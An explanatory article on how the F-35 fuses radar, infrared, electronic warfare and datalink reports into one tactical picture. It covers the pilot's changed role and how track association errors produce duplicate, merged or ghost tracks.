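# Sensor fusion in the F-35 and the fighter pilot as information manager

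## What was the fighter pilot's job before sensor fusion, and what did the F-35 change?

The F-35 Lightning II is a single-seat stealth fighter built by the American company Lockheed Martin. It comes in three versions: the F-35A for ordinary runways, the F-35B, which can land vertically, and the F-35C for aircraft carriers. Their airframes differ, but their sensors and mission software are almost the same. By June 2026 the programme included the United States, seven partner nations and twelve other customers. That month its head told senators that governments had received more than 1,300 aircraft (Masiello, 2026, *Statement of Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello*). In 2016 the fleet had 170 (Military Times, 2026, *F-35 program chief warns fleet has outgrown its support system*). *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets* (Scanlon, 2026) reported a ten-year framework to supply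 the US military with at least 850 F-35s, but Congress must still approve and fund it.

Older fighters show the pilot what each sensor has detected, while the F-35 mainly shows what its computer has worked out from all its sensors together. Each symbol the pilot sees represents a track, which is the computer's running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. A single radar echo gives only an object's position at one moment, so the computer uses a series of echoes to calculate speed and heading. It then predicts where the next echo should come from and corrects the estimate when that echo arrives.

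Sensor fusion means combining the reports of several sensors and datalinks (radio networks over which aircraft exchange data) into one track for each object. Together, the tracks form the fused picture, which the F-35 shows as a map on its tactical situation display. Situation awareness is the pilot's own understanding of what is around the aircraft, what it means and what will happen next. A pilot can have a crowded display and still have poor situation awareness, as one of the F-35's designers learned early in his flying career.

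### One intercept in an older fighter

An intercept means finding another aircraft, working out what it is, and getting into position to identify it or shoot it down. Suppose a ground controller radios the pilot of an early F-16 or F/A-18 about an unknown aircraft 40 nautical miles ahead. The radar will find it only if the pilot sets the radar up properly.

The antenna sweeps a narrow beam from side to side. The pilot chooses how wide a sector to sweep, what range to display and how far to tilt the beam up or down. A pilot who leaves the tilt alone can lose an approaching target even if it flies straight, because the angle to the target changes as it gets closer. A target 10,000 feet below the fighter is 2.4 degrees below level at 40 nautical miles and 4.7 degrees at 20. A level beam five degrees tall reaches the target at 40 miles but passes over it at 20. The pilot also has to adjust the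 gain, which is the amplification of the returning signal. Too little gain hides weak echoes, and too much fills the screen with noise.

FlyAndWire (2021), a flight-simulation hobby site, reproduces a checklist for this work from a US Navy training text. The trainee levels the antenna, adjusts the gain for the best picture, takes the controller's report of the intruder's heading and bearing, and works out a collision course. The trainee then searches with the antenna, chooses the range and sector, and tries to lock the radar onto the single target. Between 15 and 10 miles, the trainee checks whether the target has drifted off the expected line and corrects the course. In a single-seat fighter, the pilot does all of this while flying the aircraft.

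The radar is also only one of several displays. A radar warning receiver picks up other aircraft's radars and shows roughly where they are and what type they may be, but it is poor at measuring distance. A datalink display shows positions that other aircraft have reported, some of them seconds old. So the pilot may have a warning from about eleven o'clock, a radar contact 25 degrees left of the nose at 35 miles, and a datalink symbol nearby at 33 miles. These could all be one aircraft, in which case the pilot now knows its position and probably its type, or they could be two or three, in which case the radar has missed at least one. The displays don't show which is true, so the pilot has to work it out. *The Plane is a Broker of Information* (Laird, 2015) quotes a Marine pilot named Summa, who said that each sensor on the F-18 had its own display, margin of error and algorithms, and that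 the aviator, "knowing the capabilities and limitations in my system", had to put the pieces together.

Much of the public account of this older cockpit comes from Michael Skaff, who flew F-16s during the Cold War and has worked on the F-35's cockpit at Lockheed Martin since 1995. Skaff (2013) describes how even adding a second crew member only moved the work of combining sensor information to another seat. A weapon systems officer in an F-15E Strike Eagle told him of watching separate displays for radar, electronic warfare and datalink. The officer adjusted the controls, formed a mental picture, and described it aloud to the pilot and the other aircraft. In a formation of four, the four officers talked until their pictures agreed. The terse radio calls covered how many groups of aircraft there were, how far apart they were, the bearing and range of the nearest group, and whether it was closing,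 and included a request that the controller declare whose it was. Skaff estimates that doing this well took hundreds of hours of experience, and doing it well as a team took even more.

Adding information did not necessarily help. As a new F-16 pilot, Skaff flew practice fights against a unit that had just received an early military datalink. It overlaid every track, friend or foe, on the radar display, with its speed, altitude and aspect. The opposing pilots stared at the screen and lost the visual fight outside the canopy. "They died with more SA than anyone," the F-16 pilots joked. By "SA", or situation awareness, they meant the amount of data on the display; in the stricter sense of the term, the opposing pilots had very little. This is a single anecdote, and Skaff was promoting a remedy, but it shows the problem the remedy was meant to solve.

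Lemons, Carrington and colleagues (2018) write in *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* that pilots spent "precious minutes" on radar scans, tilt, gain and refresh rates while watching several displays. The four, all Lockheed Martin engineers, give no measurement of this time. The Navy checklist supports their account of the tasks, but it cannot show how heavy the burden was for a practised pilot. Not every fighter before the F-35 worked this way. Skaff describes a middle stage, which most fourth-generation fighters (broadly, the F-15, F-16 and F/A-18 generation) had reached by 2013. These aircraft showed reports from several sensors on one screen and in some cases matched those that belonged together. Their pilots still ran the sensors by hand and often faced a cluttered screen, but the change to the F-35 was smaller than a comparison with an early F-16 suggests.

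### The same intercept in an F-35

The F-35 pilot starts with the map. By design, software has already been directing the sensors. About once a second, according to Lemons and colleagues, it ranks the tracks, checks which ones need better accuracy or identification, and assigns a sensor to fill each gap. If the process works, the radar contact, the warning and the datalink report appear as one symbol. According to Skaff, red diamonds mark foes, green circles mark friends and yellow squares mark suspects.

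AFCEA's *Strike Fighter Partners With Pilot*, a magazine article published before the aircraft entered service, describes the next steps in the engagement. The pilot uses a control on the throttle to move a cursor onto the symbol. A box opens with a suggested identity, a confidence level for it, the target's speed and altitude, and the names of the sensors that supplied the data. A line from a hostile aircraft's symbol shows the range of its missiles. The pilot designates the target with a switch. If a wingman is to take it, the flight leader assigns it electronically, and the wingman receives a spoken message and a cue in the helmet display. The aircraft exchange data to do what the four Strike Eagle officers did by talking to each other.

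The article relies on a Lockheed Martin programme director and on the behaviour of simulators, so it is good evidence of what the designers intended but weak evidence of what happens in combat. The intended change is still important. Pilots used to have to work out whether three marks were one aircraft, but the F-35 pilot has to judge whether one symbol is right, which the box under the cursor helps them check.

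The cockpit around that symbol is deliberately bare. Skaff (2012) explains in *The F-35 Cockpit* that the designers took everything out and put back only what made the aircraft more effective in combat. The cockpit now consists mainly of a touchscreen 20 inches wide and 8 inches high, which the pilot can divide into as many as twelve windows. One of Skaff's sample layouts gives the largest window to the tactical situation display and two others to the targeting camera and the radar's ground map. The pilot can therefore still see the individual sensors' views, though they no longer form the main picture.

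Pilots pushed the design towards more choice. They asked for an extra large window and, as Skaff told Laird, turned down a plan to reserve one half of the screen for air targets and the other for ground targets. With that flexibility, someone must decide what to show. Skaff's favourite comparison is a web search with ten thousand results, where the right one is somewhere on page five. Pooling data between aircraft makes this problem worse, because each aircraft has more information to share with the others. In 2015, when the first squadrons already had the aircraft, Skaff said of the problem, "that's what we're wrestling with now".

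The designers also adopted a less ambitious goal for pilot workload. According to SLDinfo's *Shaping a Manageable Workload for the Pilot* (2012), the goal some fifteen years earlier had been "low workload". The team came to think this unrealistic over a dense target area with modern threats in the air and on the ground, and changed the goal to a "manageable single seat" workload. The abstract of Skaff's *F-35 Lightning II Cockpit Vision* (2010) already uses the new wording. Fusion therefore had to free enough of the pilot's attention for one person to cope.

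### Sensor manager, tactician, information manager

Writers on the F-35 use three names for the pilot's job, often as if they were interchangeable.

The F-35's designers call the pilot's old job "sensor manager," and they mean it as a criticism. According to Skaff, each new sensor came with its own control panel, until the pilot "was relegated to the role of sensor manager" and had little time left for tactics. The term describes the chores fairly but leaves out what pilots learned from doing them. A pilot who has spent years adjusting a radar knows when its readings tend to be wrong. Summa's remark about knowing the system's limitations describes this skill, and automatic sensor control gives pilots fewer chances to acquire it.

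The F-35's designers call the pilot's new job "tactician". Skaff's 2012 briefing states the cockpit's philosophy as "return the pilot to the role of tactician", and six years later Lemons and colleagues called the same idea the driving force behind the whole avionics plan. Tony Wilson, a Lockheed Martin flight operations chief, told The National Interest's *Sensor Fusion* that F-35 pilots are more than sensor managers, calling them "true tacticians". All of these sources are from the manufacturer. "Return" refers to the era of John Boyd, the US Air Force colonel who described air combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Pilots in Boyd's day fought mostly by eye, with simple radars, and whoever got through the loop fastest tended to win. Skaff argues that a machine can now do much of the observing and some of the orienting, leaving the pilot to decide and act, which assumes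 that the machine's picture is good enough to base decisions on.

The term "information manager" comes from outside the F-35 programme. The Aviationist's *A new breed of fighter pilots for easy-to-fly high tech fighter jets* (2011), by the journalist David Cenciotti, describes modern fighter pilots as "more like system administrators or information managers" than the Top Guns of legend. AFCEA similarly called the F-35 pilot "his or her own chief information officer". Cenciotti's best evidence is a rough estimate from one unnamed Italian pilot who had just flown the Eurofighter Typhoon, not the F-35, over Libya. The pilot reckoned that handling the aircraft had once taken 80 per cent of a pilot's effort and now took no more than 20, while the flow of information could be overwhelming. Salvatore Ferrara, an Italian officer assigned to the F-35 programme, was less persuaded that the job called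 for a new breed of pilot. Ferrara, who had flown the F-104, expected future pilots to need roughly the same traits as past ones, but to apply them to digital information instead of flight mechanics.

Of the three terms, "information manager" is the most useful for asking what can go wrong, provided it means a pilot whose main work is to judge, query and act on information that a machine has already sorted. Like a "tactician", an information manager acts on the picture, but is also responsible for the picture itself. The F-35's cursor box shows a confidence figure and a list of sensors, which would have little purpose if the designers had not considered that responsibility part of the pilot's job.

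### What the machine does and what it leaves to the pilot

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the work more exactly, into four stages at which a machine can help: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from not at all to completely. They also warn that automation changes what people do rather than simply taking tasks away from them.

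| Stage | Early F-16 or F/A-18 | F-35 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Pilot sets scan, tilt and gain | Software directs the sensors |
| Analysing it | Pilot merges the displays mentally | Software builds the tracks and suggests identities |
| Choosing an action | Pilot | Pilot, with aids such as missile-range lines |
| Carrying it out | Pilot | Pilot for weapons; software for some routine and emergency steps |

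Sensor fusion belongs to the first two stages, but other F-35 systems go further. The F-35B automatically ejects the pilot if something goes wrong in vertical flight because, as Skaff notes, no human could react in time. AFCEA describes a checklist that automatically switches on chosen systems when the aircraft enters hostile airspace but leaves the master arm switch for the weapons to the pilot. Both systems carry out fixed responses to narrow conditions, without comparing tactics.

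The rules-of-engagement assistant that Lemons and colleagues mention is a harder case. Rules of engagement are the orders that say when a pilot may use force. The pilot programs a rule into the assistant, which then checks whether the evidence on a track, and the confidence in it, meet that rule for a declaration of identity. Strictly, this is analysis, because the software checks whether there is enough evidence to call the track hostile but doesn't propose an attack. But when a hostile declaration is the last condition for permission to fire, this analysis is close to a recommendation.

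With that exception, the F-35 is close to a test of machine-sorted information on its own, since the pilot still makes the tactical choices. This is useful because any system that advises a pilot on what to attack needs a picture to base its advice on. If F-35 pilots fail to notice that the display has misidentified an aircraft or shows one that is not there, they do so without a machine urging them towards a decision, and adding advice would not by itself fix the problem. If they do notice such errors, we can infer less about how they would handle advice, because a pilot who is good at catching a doubtful symbol may still find it hard, with only seconds to decide, to reject a recommendation based on a picture that looks sound.

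## How does the F-35 turn sensor reports into one picture?

A pilot needs some idea of how the computer produced a symbol on the map to judge whether it is right. Thomas Frey, Lockheed Martin's chief scientist for information fusion, explained the process in 2018 with a hypothetical example, reported by Aviation Today. Thirty-five aircraft are flying near an F-35. The F-35's infrared sensors pick up all of them but show only each one's direction, not whose side it is on. The electronic warfare system, which detects other aircraft's transmissions, picks up 22. Six are inside the radar's field of view. The pilot's map nevertheless shows all 35, each with a position and an identity.

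That makes 63 detections of 35 aircraft before anyone else has sent a report. The software has to work out which detections belong to the same aircraft and find ranges for the 29 aircraft outside the radar's view. It can find those ranges by crossing the lines of sight from several F-35s or by using positions that friendly forces have sent. Frey's case is an illustration, not a test result, and everything in it works correctly. Most of the public detail on how the software works comes from Frey and other Lockheed Martin engineers, who give no figures for the accuracy of the fused tracks.

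### Five sensor systems and two datalinks

The F-35 carries five sensor systems, which Lemons and colleagues describe, and receives data over two datalinks. Lockheed Martin has not published each sensor's accuracy, so some of the strengths and weaknesses below are those of the sensor type in general. C. A. Noonan, an engineer at British Aerospace, describes these general traits in a chapter of the NATO handbook *Multi-Sensor Multi-Target Data Fusion, Tracking and Identification Techniques for Guidance and Control* (Liang, Butler and colleagues, 1996).

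| System | Good at | Poor at |
|---|---|---|
| AN/APG-81 radar | Range and closing speed | Angle (only fair); anything outside its forward view; staying hidden, since it transmits |
| AN/ASQ-239 electronic warfare system | Recognising radars by their signals | Silent aircraft; range; often precise direction |
| AN/AAQ-40 Electro-Optical Targeting System | Precise direction; magnified infrared image; range with its laser | Watching a wide area; bad weather |
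| AN/AAQ-37 Distributed Aperture System | Heat in every direction at once, especially missile launches | Range; distant aircraft |
| AN/ASQ-242 communications, navigation and identification system | Friendly aircraft that answer a coded query; the F-35's own position | Aircraft that do not answer, for whatever reason |
| MADL | Detailed tracks from other F-35s | Reaching almost any other type of aircraft |
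| Link 16 | Tracks from many kinds of aircraft, ships and ground units | Detail; staying hidden |

The radar has a fixed antenna made of many small transmitting and receiving modules, and a computer steers their combined beam almost instantly. According to SLDinfo's *The F-35 and Advanced Sensor Fusion* (2012), the radar alternates between searching the air and the ground so quickly that the pilot sees both results at the same time. It covers about 10,000 square degrees, roughly a quarter of the full sphere around the aircraft. The six fixed infrared cameras of the Distributed Aperture System cover the whole sphere. If a target leaves the radar's view, the software can use the cameras to keep tracking it until the radar can pick it up again.

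Radar and infrared also make up for each other's weaknesses. In an example from Skaff (2013), an infrared search measures a target's direction very accurately but its range poorly or not at all, so the software points the radar along the same line to measure the range. Accurate direction matters because an error of one degree at 40 nautical miles puts a target 0.7 nautical miles to one side of its true position.

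Noonan points out that measuring a target's speed and heading also requires both radar and an infrared sensor. Radar measures how fast a target is approaching much more precisely than how fast it is moving sideways. The bearing of an aircraft crossing at 500 knots, 40 nautical miles away, changes by only about 0.2 degrees a second. An infrared sensor can measure that change, and multiplying it by the distance measured by radar gives the sideways speed.

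The electronic warfare system has twelve receivers, fed by antennas around the airframe that measure a signal's direction from side to side but not up and down. It can also use the radar's larger antenna to pick up weak signals. In 1996 Noonan called the direction data from such systems relatively poor. Lemons and colleagues list accurate direction finding among the design aims of the F-35's much newer system, but do not say how accurate it is. The system is most useful for identification, because a radar's signal often reveals what is carrying it, but this works only when the opponent's radar is on.

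The other systems depend on the communications, navigation and identification system because it contains the satellite and inertial navigation equipment. The computer can turn a direction measured from the F-35 into a position on a map only if it has the aircraft's own position and orientation.

The two datalinks differ in what they carry. MADL, the Multifunction Advanced Data Link, sends other F-35s each track's position and velocity, features that help identify it, and measurements from passive radio listening. It also sends the track's covariance, the computer's estimate of how uncertain the position and velocity are. Greg Lemons described it to Aviation Today as a way to extend one avionics system across several aircraft, normally a formation of four. Link 16 is older, and most NATO aircraft, ships and ground units share it. SLDinfo's *Flying with the Common Operational Picture (COP)*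 (2012) says that enemies can detect Link 16 transmissions and that the link is poorly integrated with the sensors of older fighters. Lemons also said the standard leaves so much room for interpretation that what a sender thinks is good information for other aircraft can really be "something that confuses their software". The F-35 team carried a Link 16 receiver on test flights to see what other aircraft would receive.

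Sharing data between F-35s could also help aircraft that have no radar. In June 2026, TWZ's *It's Official* reported that the US Marine Corps had accepted six such F-35s. Their intended radar, the AN/APG-85, is late, and the first production sets are due in April 2028. The older AN/APG-81 does not fit the mounting built for the new radar. A pilot in one of these aircraft could still see tracks based on another F-35's radar, sent over MADL, but the two aircraft would have to stay linked and the one with the radar would have to transmit more. TWZ also judges that the remaining sensors cannot replace a radar.

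### From a report to a track

Some reports reach the fusion software as single measurements, such as one radar range and angle. Others are tracks that a sensor's own processor, or another aircraft, has calculated from many measurements. Noonan prefers single measurements when matching is difficult, because they allow more accurate tracks. Ready-made tracks put less load on the aircraft's internal network and let each sensor have a processor suited to it. Lemons and colleagues say the F-35 uses both. One software module handles objects in the air and another handles objects on the surface, and reports on anything that could be either go to both.

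The software first has to convert the reports to a common time and coordinate system. An aircraft flying at 500 knots covers about 257 metres in a second, so even a slightly old report gives the wrong position. Fusion software usually corrects for this by predicting the track forward to the time of the new report.

Data association comes next. This is the step that decides whether a new report belongs to an existing track or starts a new one. The standard textbook test compares the gap between two positions with the uncertainty of both. In one dimension it is

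d² = (x₁ − x₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two positions and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, a measure of typical error. The square of a standard deviation is the variance. If d² is below a chosen threshold, the software treats the two as the same object. A common threshold is 3.84. If two reports do come from one object, and their errors follow the usual bell curve, d² will fall below 3.84 in 95 per cent of cases. The other 5 per cent are true matches that the test rejects, which is one way a duplicate track can begin.

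Once a pair has passed, the software combines the two positions. The standard rule weights each by the inverse of its variance, so the more certain report counts for more:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

In an example with invented numbers, the radar puts a target at 0 metres on a line running across the fighter's view, with a standard deviation of 200 metres. The infrared sensor puts it at 120 metres, with a standard deviation of 50 metres. The squared gap is 14,400 and the summed variances are 42,500, so d² is 0.34. That is far below the threshold of 3.84, so the software merges the reports. The infrared report has sixteen times the weight of the radar report, so the merged position is about 113 metres. Its standard deviation is about 48.5 metres, slightly smaller than that of the infrared report alone. The radar also supplies the range.

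The same numbers show why Noonan calls combining reports easy and matching them hard. With these two sensors, the test accepts any gap up to about 404 metres. A perfect infrared sensor would make the merged position perfect, but the test would still accept gaps of up to 392 metres because the radar's uncertainty dominates the sum. Matching is therefore only about as precise as the worst sensor, even though the merged position is at least as accurate as the best sensor's. Two aircraft flying 300 metres apart could each pass as the source of the same report. Tightening the threshold would reject more false matches but also more true ones.

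Yaakov Bar-Shalom's lecture slides, *Target Tracking and Data Fusion*, give the same sequence for two tracks from different sensors. The system tests whether the tracks have a common origin and combines them only if they pass. Real systems work in several dimensions at once, including velocity, so they use a covariance matrix instead of a single variance. Lemons and colleagues confirm that the F-35 associates reports before combining them and keeps a covariance for every track. The aircraft's algorithms and thresholds are not public.

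Noonan simulated a fight between two formations of four aircraft to compare two association methods, which match sensor reports to aircraft. Both methods received identical reports. One used the whole history of each track when matching, while the other used only the latest reports. Both eventually matched the reports correctly, but the method that used history was generally more accurate and recovered faster when two targets appeared to cross. Noonan considered the other method's slowness a major disadvantage for a fighter.

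The combining rule also assumes that the two reports have independent errors. Suppose an F-35 sends its merged position, with the standard deviation of 48.5 metres, to a wingman, whose aircraft sends it back as a new report. Combining the two copies would cut the stated standard deviation to 34.3 metres without any new measurement. According to Frey, the F-35 guards against this by sending out only what its own sensors have observed, not its complete picture, which includes what others have reported ("rumors", in Frey's word). This removes the most obvious kind of double counting, but Bar-Shalom warns that two tracks can have related errors even when the sensors behind them are independent, for example because both trackers may mispredict the same turn.

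Skaff explains that aircraft in a linked formation share data, from which each aircraft's computer builds its own picture. These pictures should agree closely when all the data gets through, but they can differ when some of it is late or missing. This qualifies the common claim, which Skaff also makes, that all the pilots see the same picture.

Finally, the software updates the track's position, velocity, covariance and identity and publishes them in a central track file. The cockpit displays, weapons and countermeasures all use this fusion output, so an error in a track can affect the weapons as well as the displays.

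### Choosing where to look

The track file also controls the sensors. The once-a-second check that Lemons and colleagues describe puts anything missing from a track, or not accurate enough, on a list of information needs. A scheduler works through the list by priority, picks a sensor and a mode for each need, and reserves some sensor time for searching the rest of the sky. The new measurements then go through association like any others, and the loop starts again.

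The F-35 might be tracking a nearby aircraft with an accurate position but no identity, and a distant one with a clear identity but a vague position. Frey says the software gives a nearby target high priority because the pilot will soon have to make a decision about it. The scheduler might therefore turn the targeting camera towards the nearby aircraft and leave the distant one for later. Pilots of older fighters made that choice themselves by moving the antenna, whereas the F-35's computer controls where the sensors look as well as what the pilot is shown.

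An area of the map may therefore be empty because nothing is there or because the sensors have spent little time on it. Noonan warned that in fighters generally, keeping accurate tracks on a few important targets concentrates the radar and infrared sensor on a small region, so the aircraft has to rely on datalinks and its electronic warfare receivers for the rest. Lemons and colleagues say that the F-35's scheduler balances accurate tracking with wider coverage, but they don't say how.

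Another difficulty is that the loop may not catch confident mistakes. If the software has given a track the wrong identity with high confidence, the track has no shortfall to prompt the scheduler to send a sensor to look again. Frey does say that the system constantly rechecks its conclusions, and a contradictory report could still arrive by chance or from a wingman. But as publicly described, the loop looks for missing information rather than errors.

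Pilots can intervene, but only if they have a reason to be suspicious. Frey says they can ask for information on particular targets. SLDinfo describes pilots steering the targeting camera by hand and pointing the radar wherever the helmet is facing. Selecting something on one F-35's display may also direct another F-35's sensors at it.

### Identity, mission data files and the rules-of-engagement assistant

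Sensors can measure position, but the computer has to infer identity from clues. A friendly aircraft may answer a coded query or report its own position over a datalink. A radar signal may match a known type. The F-35 uses such evidence to estimate whether an object is friendly or hostile, its class and its type, and attaches a confidence level to the estimate. Frey describes this confidence as a percentage. Lockheed Martin has not published how the software calculates it.

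A computer can calculate such a percentage with Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. In another invented example, the computer considers only two types of aircraft, one friendly and one hostile, and starts with even odds. A radar signal that the hostile type would produce four times as often as the friendly one raises the probability of "hostile" to 80 per cent. A separate clue, twice as likely from the hostile type, raises it to 89 per cent. If the aircraft is really a third type that the computer has no record of, the calculation will still give 89 per cent, unless the designers have reserved some probability for "none of these".

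The record of known types comes largely from the mission data file, a preloaded library of emitters and threats that the aircraft uses to recognise what it senses. Intelligence staff, engineers and testers prepare the file for a particular region. It describes the signals of radars the pilot may meet, and the electronic warfare system compares the signals it receives with those descriptions. According to Lemons and colleagues, the file is also used to schedule the receivers' scans for signals. An omission from the file can therefore affect which signals the aircraft searches for as well as which it recognises.

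General Jeffrey Harrigian and Colonel Max Marosko, who both flew the F-22, say in *Fifth Generation Air Combat* (2017) that fifth-generation aircraft such as the F-35 and F-22 rely on mission data files to identify friendly, neutral and enemy systems accurately. They expected opponents to change how their equipment operates once fighting began, and wanted new files to reach the aircraft quickly. In peacetime a file normally takes three months to produce. Naval Aviation News' *NAWCWD Team Delivers F-35 MDF in Record Time* (2025) describes a rush job for a Marine squadron whose aircraft carrier received orders to the Middle East earlier than planned. The team finished the file in six weeks, with more than 100 intelligence updates and design features, but it arrived two weeks after the squadron did.

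Testing a file thoroughly is also difficult. The Pentagon test office, formally the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reports to Congress on US weapons independently of the programmes that build them. In 2020 it found that the American laboratory that prepares the files still lacked the equipment to test them fully against realistic threats. The F-35 programme had also recently cut funding for flight tests of new files. The finding is six years old, but unlike most public information about the files, it comes from outside the programme.

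The rules-of-engagement assistant uses the resulting confidence. Lemons and colleagues place the assistant inside the identification step, so its check runs each time the software updates a track's identity, and the result is stored with the track. They give no example of a rule, but a simple one might require 90 per cent confidence that the aircraft is a hostile type and no reply to the coded query. The track in the invented example, at 89 per cent, would narrowly fail, and one more weak clue would be enough for it to pass.

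When programming the rule, the pilot decides how much evidence is enough, and the software applies that decision to every track. This is consistent and saves time, but a fixed rule treats a well-founded 90 per cent the same as one based on an incomplete library. Lockheed Martin (2026) has since flight-tested an AI model that puts a separate identification on the pilot's display.

### What reaches the cockpit

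The display software turns the track file into symbols. According to SLDinfo, the tactical situation display measures 10 by 7 inches, about half the width of the main screen, and the pilot can set up three versions of it and show two at once. Each half of the screen has its own power supply and computer, and either half can show any page, so the pilot can still call up the map if one half fails. The aircraft also records the screen for debriefing.

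An upgrade called Technology Refresh 3 is bringing a newer screen and new mission computers to the fleet. According to *F-35 Lightning II*, the fiscal 2025 chapter from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), 158 aircraft had been delivered with them by the end of September 2025, but none of those delivered to the US services was ready for combat. American pilots' combat experience with the fused picture up to that point therefore comes from the older equipment.

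The helmet shows some of the same information against the outside world. It replaces the fixed glass head-up display of older fighters and projects symbols onto the visor across an area 40 degrees by 30. A tracker measures where the pilot's head is pointing so that each symbol stays over the object it marks. The pilot can also use the infrared cameras' image to look "through" the floor of the aircraft. When the cameras detect a missile launch, a voice announces its direction and a symbol appears around the missile, even if the pilot cannot see it. The helmet display has only one colour, so it cannot show the red, green and yellow of the main screen. Skaff says that friends, foes and suspects have different shapes so that pilots need not rely on colour alone.

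The F-35's map shows only what the software has accepted as a track, so the pilot doesn't see reports discarded as noise or much of the evidence behind each symbol. The pilot of an early F-16, by contrast, could see a faint echo on the radar screen and wonder what it was. According to SLDinfo, engineers gave F-35 test pilots a control that limits the display to one sensor's tracks, because of concerns that fusion would make it difficult to isolate and test a single sensor. Even then, the pilot sees a track that the computer has calculated, not the original echoes.

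Uncertainty about position gets lost too. The box under the cursor gives a confidence for the identity, but neither Skaff nor Lemons and colleagues mention a mark on the map that shows the position covariance. Without one, a track accurate to 50 metres would look the same as one accurate only to several kilometres.

Showing the covariance would help with some kinds of doubt but not all. Suppose the radar and infrared reports in the first example had been 400 metres apart instead of 120. The test value would have been 3.76, just under the threshold, and the software would have merged them at about 376 metres. The standard rule would again have given an uncertainty of 48.5 metres, the same as if the two sensors had agreed perfectly, because it ignores the gap between the reports. The pilot would have had no sign that the computer had come close to showing two aircraft.

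## Why can one aircraft appear as two, or appear where there is none?

The software decides whether two reports belong to one aircraft by comparing the gap between them with the uncertainty stated for each. This works as long as the real errors are about as large as the stated ones. If the real errors are larger, the software can fail to match two good reports of one aircraft and create a duplicate track, which testers also call a split track. If two aircraft fly close together, it can mistake reports of both for reports of one and show a single merged track. It can also create a false track, where no real object exists, from noise or from a wrong combination of real measurements.

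Engineers have seen these errors in air defence radars, surveillance aircraft and robots, and the theory behind them is well established. The F-35's builders and testers acknowledge duplicate and false tracks but have rarely explained what caused them, and there are no public figures for how often each cause occurs.

### Misalignment and late reports

Two F-35s can compare positions for a target only if each has an accurate measurement of its own position and heading. If one aircraft's navigation system places it 250 metres too far east, it will report every target 250 metres too far east. The effect of a heading error grows with distance, so an error of 0.2 degrees shifts a target's reported position by about 130 metres at 20 nautical miles and 260 metres at 40.

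In an invented example, two F-35s track the same target, each with a standard deviation of 50 metres, but an alignment error puts their reports 250 metres apart. The software divides the squared gap, 62,500, by the sum of the variances, 5,000, to get a test value of 12.5. This exceeds the threshold of 3.84, which corresponds to a gap of about 139 metres, so the software treats the reports as two objects and shows a second symbol on the map. *On Universal Sensor Registration* (2018) describes the same failure in trackers generally.

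The covariance describes how widely an aircraft's reports scatter, so it doesn't show whether the aircraft is misaligned. A misaligned aircraft's reports can be grouped as tightly as ever around the wrong place.

Timing errors have a similar effect. If the target is flying at 500 knots, a clock that is one second out shifts its reported position about as far as the misalignment in the example. A late report does less harm if its time stamp is right, because the software can allow for the delay. But reports can also arrive in the wrong order. In *Multi-Sensor Tracking and Data Fusion*, Cormack (2022), a fusion engineer at the defence company Leonardo UK, warns that processing them in that order can split a track or start several tracks on one object. Cormack adds that researchers often avoid the problem in their papers by assuming that all the sensors are synchronised.

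Software can correct a misalignment by comparing targets that both aircraft can see. If one aircraft's reports are all shifted in the same direction, the aircraft is probably the cause, not the targets. *Radar networks* (2020), a review of the field, describes methods that continually estimate this shift and remove it, though some need a lot of computing. The software also has to match some targets before it can measure the misalignment, and the misalignment makes matching difficult. According to *On Universal Sensor Registration*, comparing two sensors can give only their misalignment relative to each other, while three or more can allow an absolute correction. Two F-35s could therefore report closely matching positions that are both wrong. Cormack says that slowly growing errors can be harder to spot than an outright loss of satellite navigation.

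### Fewer duplicates, more wrong merges

Raising the threshold would remove the duplicate in the example, but with a threshold just above 12.5, the software would still reject about half the pairs of reports, because random errors change the gap from one pair to the next. Merging 95 per cent of the pairs would require a threshold of about 27, which allows gaps of up to 366 metres.

Now suppose that the two F-35s are perfectly aligned and each has detected a different one of two aircraft flying 250 metres apart. The gaps between the reports are the same as before, so the software would again merge them 95 per cent of the time. The single track would typically lie halfway between the two aircraft, 125 metres from each, with a stated standard deviation of only 35 metres.

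No threshold can prevent both errors, because the test uses only the size of the gap and the stated uncertainties. Other information can help. If one F-35's radar shows two separate echoes at the same moment, for example, there are probably two objects. Liggins, Chong and colleagues, in *Distributed Fusion Architectures and Algorithms for Target Tracking*, describe three ways to match reports when several are possible:

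- Nearest neighbour takes the report closest to the predicted position. It needs little computing but can fail when targets are close together or there is a lot of clutter.
- Joint probabilistic data association uses all the nearby reports, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Heavy clutter can pull the track away from the target.
- Multiple hypothesis tracking keeps several explanations open until later reports favour one. It can do better in complex situations, but it takes more computing and delays a firm answer.

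Lockheed Martin has not said which method the F-35 uses to decide whether two tracks belong to the same aircraft. Even a long track history may not be enough to tell, since two aircraft in close formation have nearly the same speed and heading, as do a track and its duplicate.

Pilots can spot a duplicate more easily than a wrong merge. A duplicate adds a symbol, often one that moves in step with its neighbour, and a suspicious pilot can point the targeting camera at it or ask a wingman. A wrong merge shows two aircraft as one ordinary symbol, so nothing prompts the pilot to check. The pilot might discover the missing aircraft only when a controller mentions it or it comes into view.

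Both errors can be dangerous. A pilot who takes a duplicate for a second aircraft may waste a missile on it or send a wingman after it. A pilot who attacks a track that wrongly merges two aircraft may not know that the second one is there. If one of the two is friendly, the track could also show the hostile aircraft's identity at a position close to the friendly one.

A count of duplicates is not enough to judge whether a software change has improved the picture, because the change may also have hidden real aircraft. *An Open Architecture for Data Fusion* (Mitchell and Schuck, 2024) lists broader measures of quality, including whether there are spurious tracks, whether all the information about an object ends up in its track, and whether the track continues for as long as a sensor can observe the object.

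### Directions without ranges

Two F-35s can find a target's distance by crossing their lines of sight, but when other targets are present, the software also has to work out which lines belong together.

Suppose two F-35s fly north, side by side and 10 nautical miles apart, with a target 40 nautical miles directly ahead of each. Each F-35 measures the direction to both targets, giving one line straight ahead and one slanting toward the target in front of its wingman. If the software pairs the lines correctly, they cross at the two real targets. But the two slanting lines also cross each other, midway between the F-35s and 20 nautical miles ahead. If the software pairs those two, it will show a nonexistent aircraft at half the distance to the real targets.

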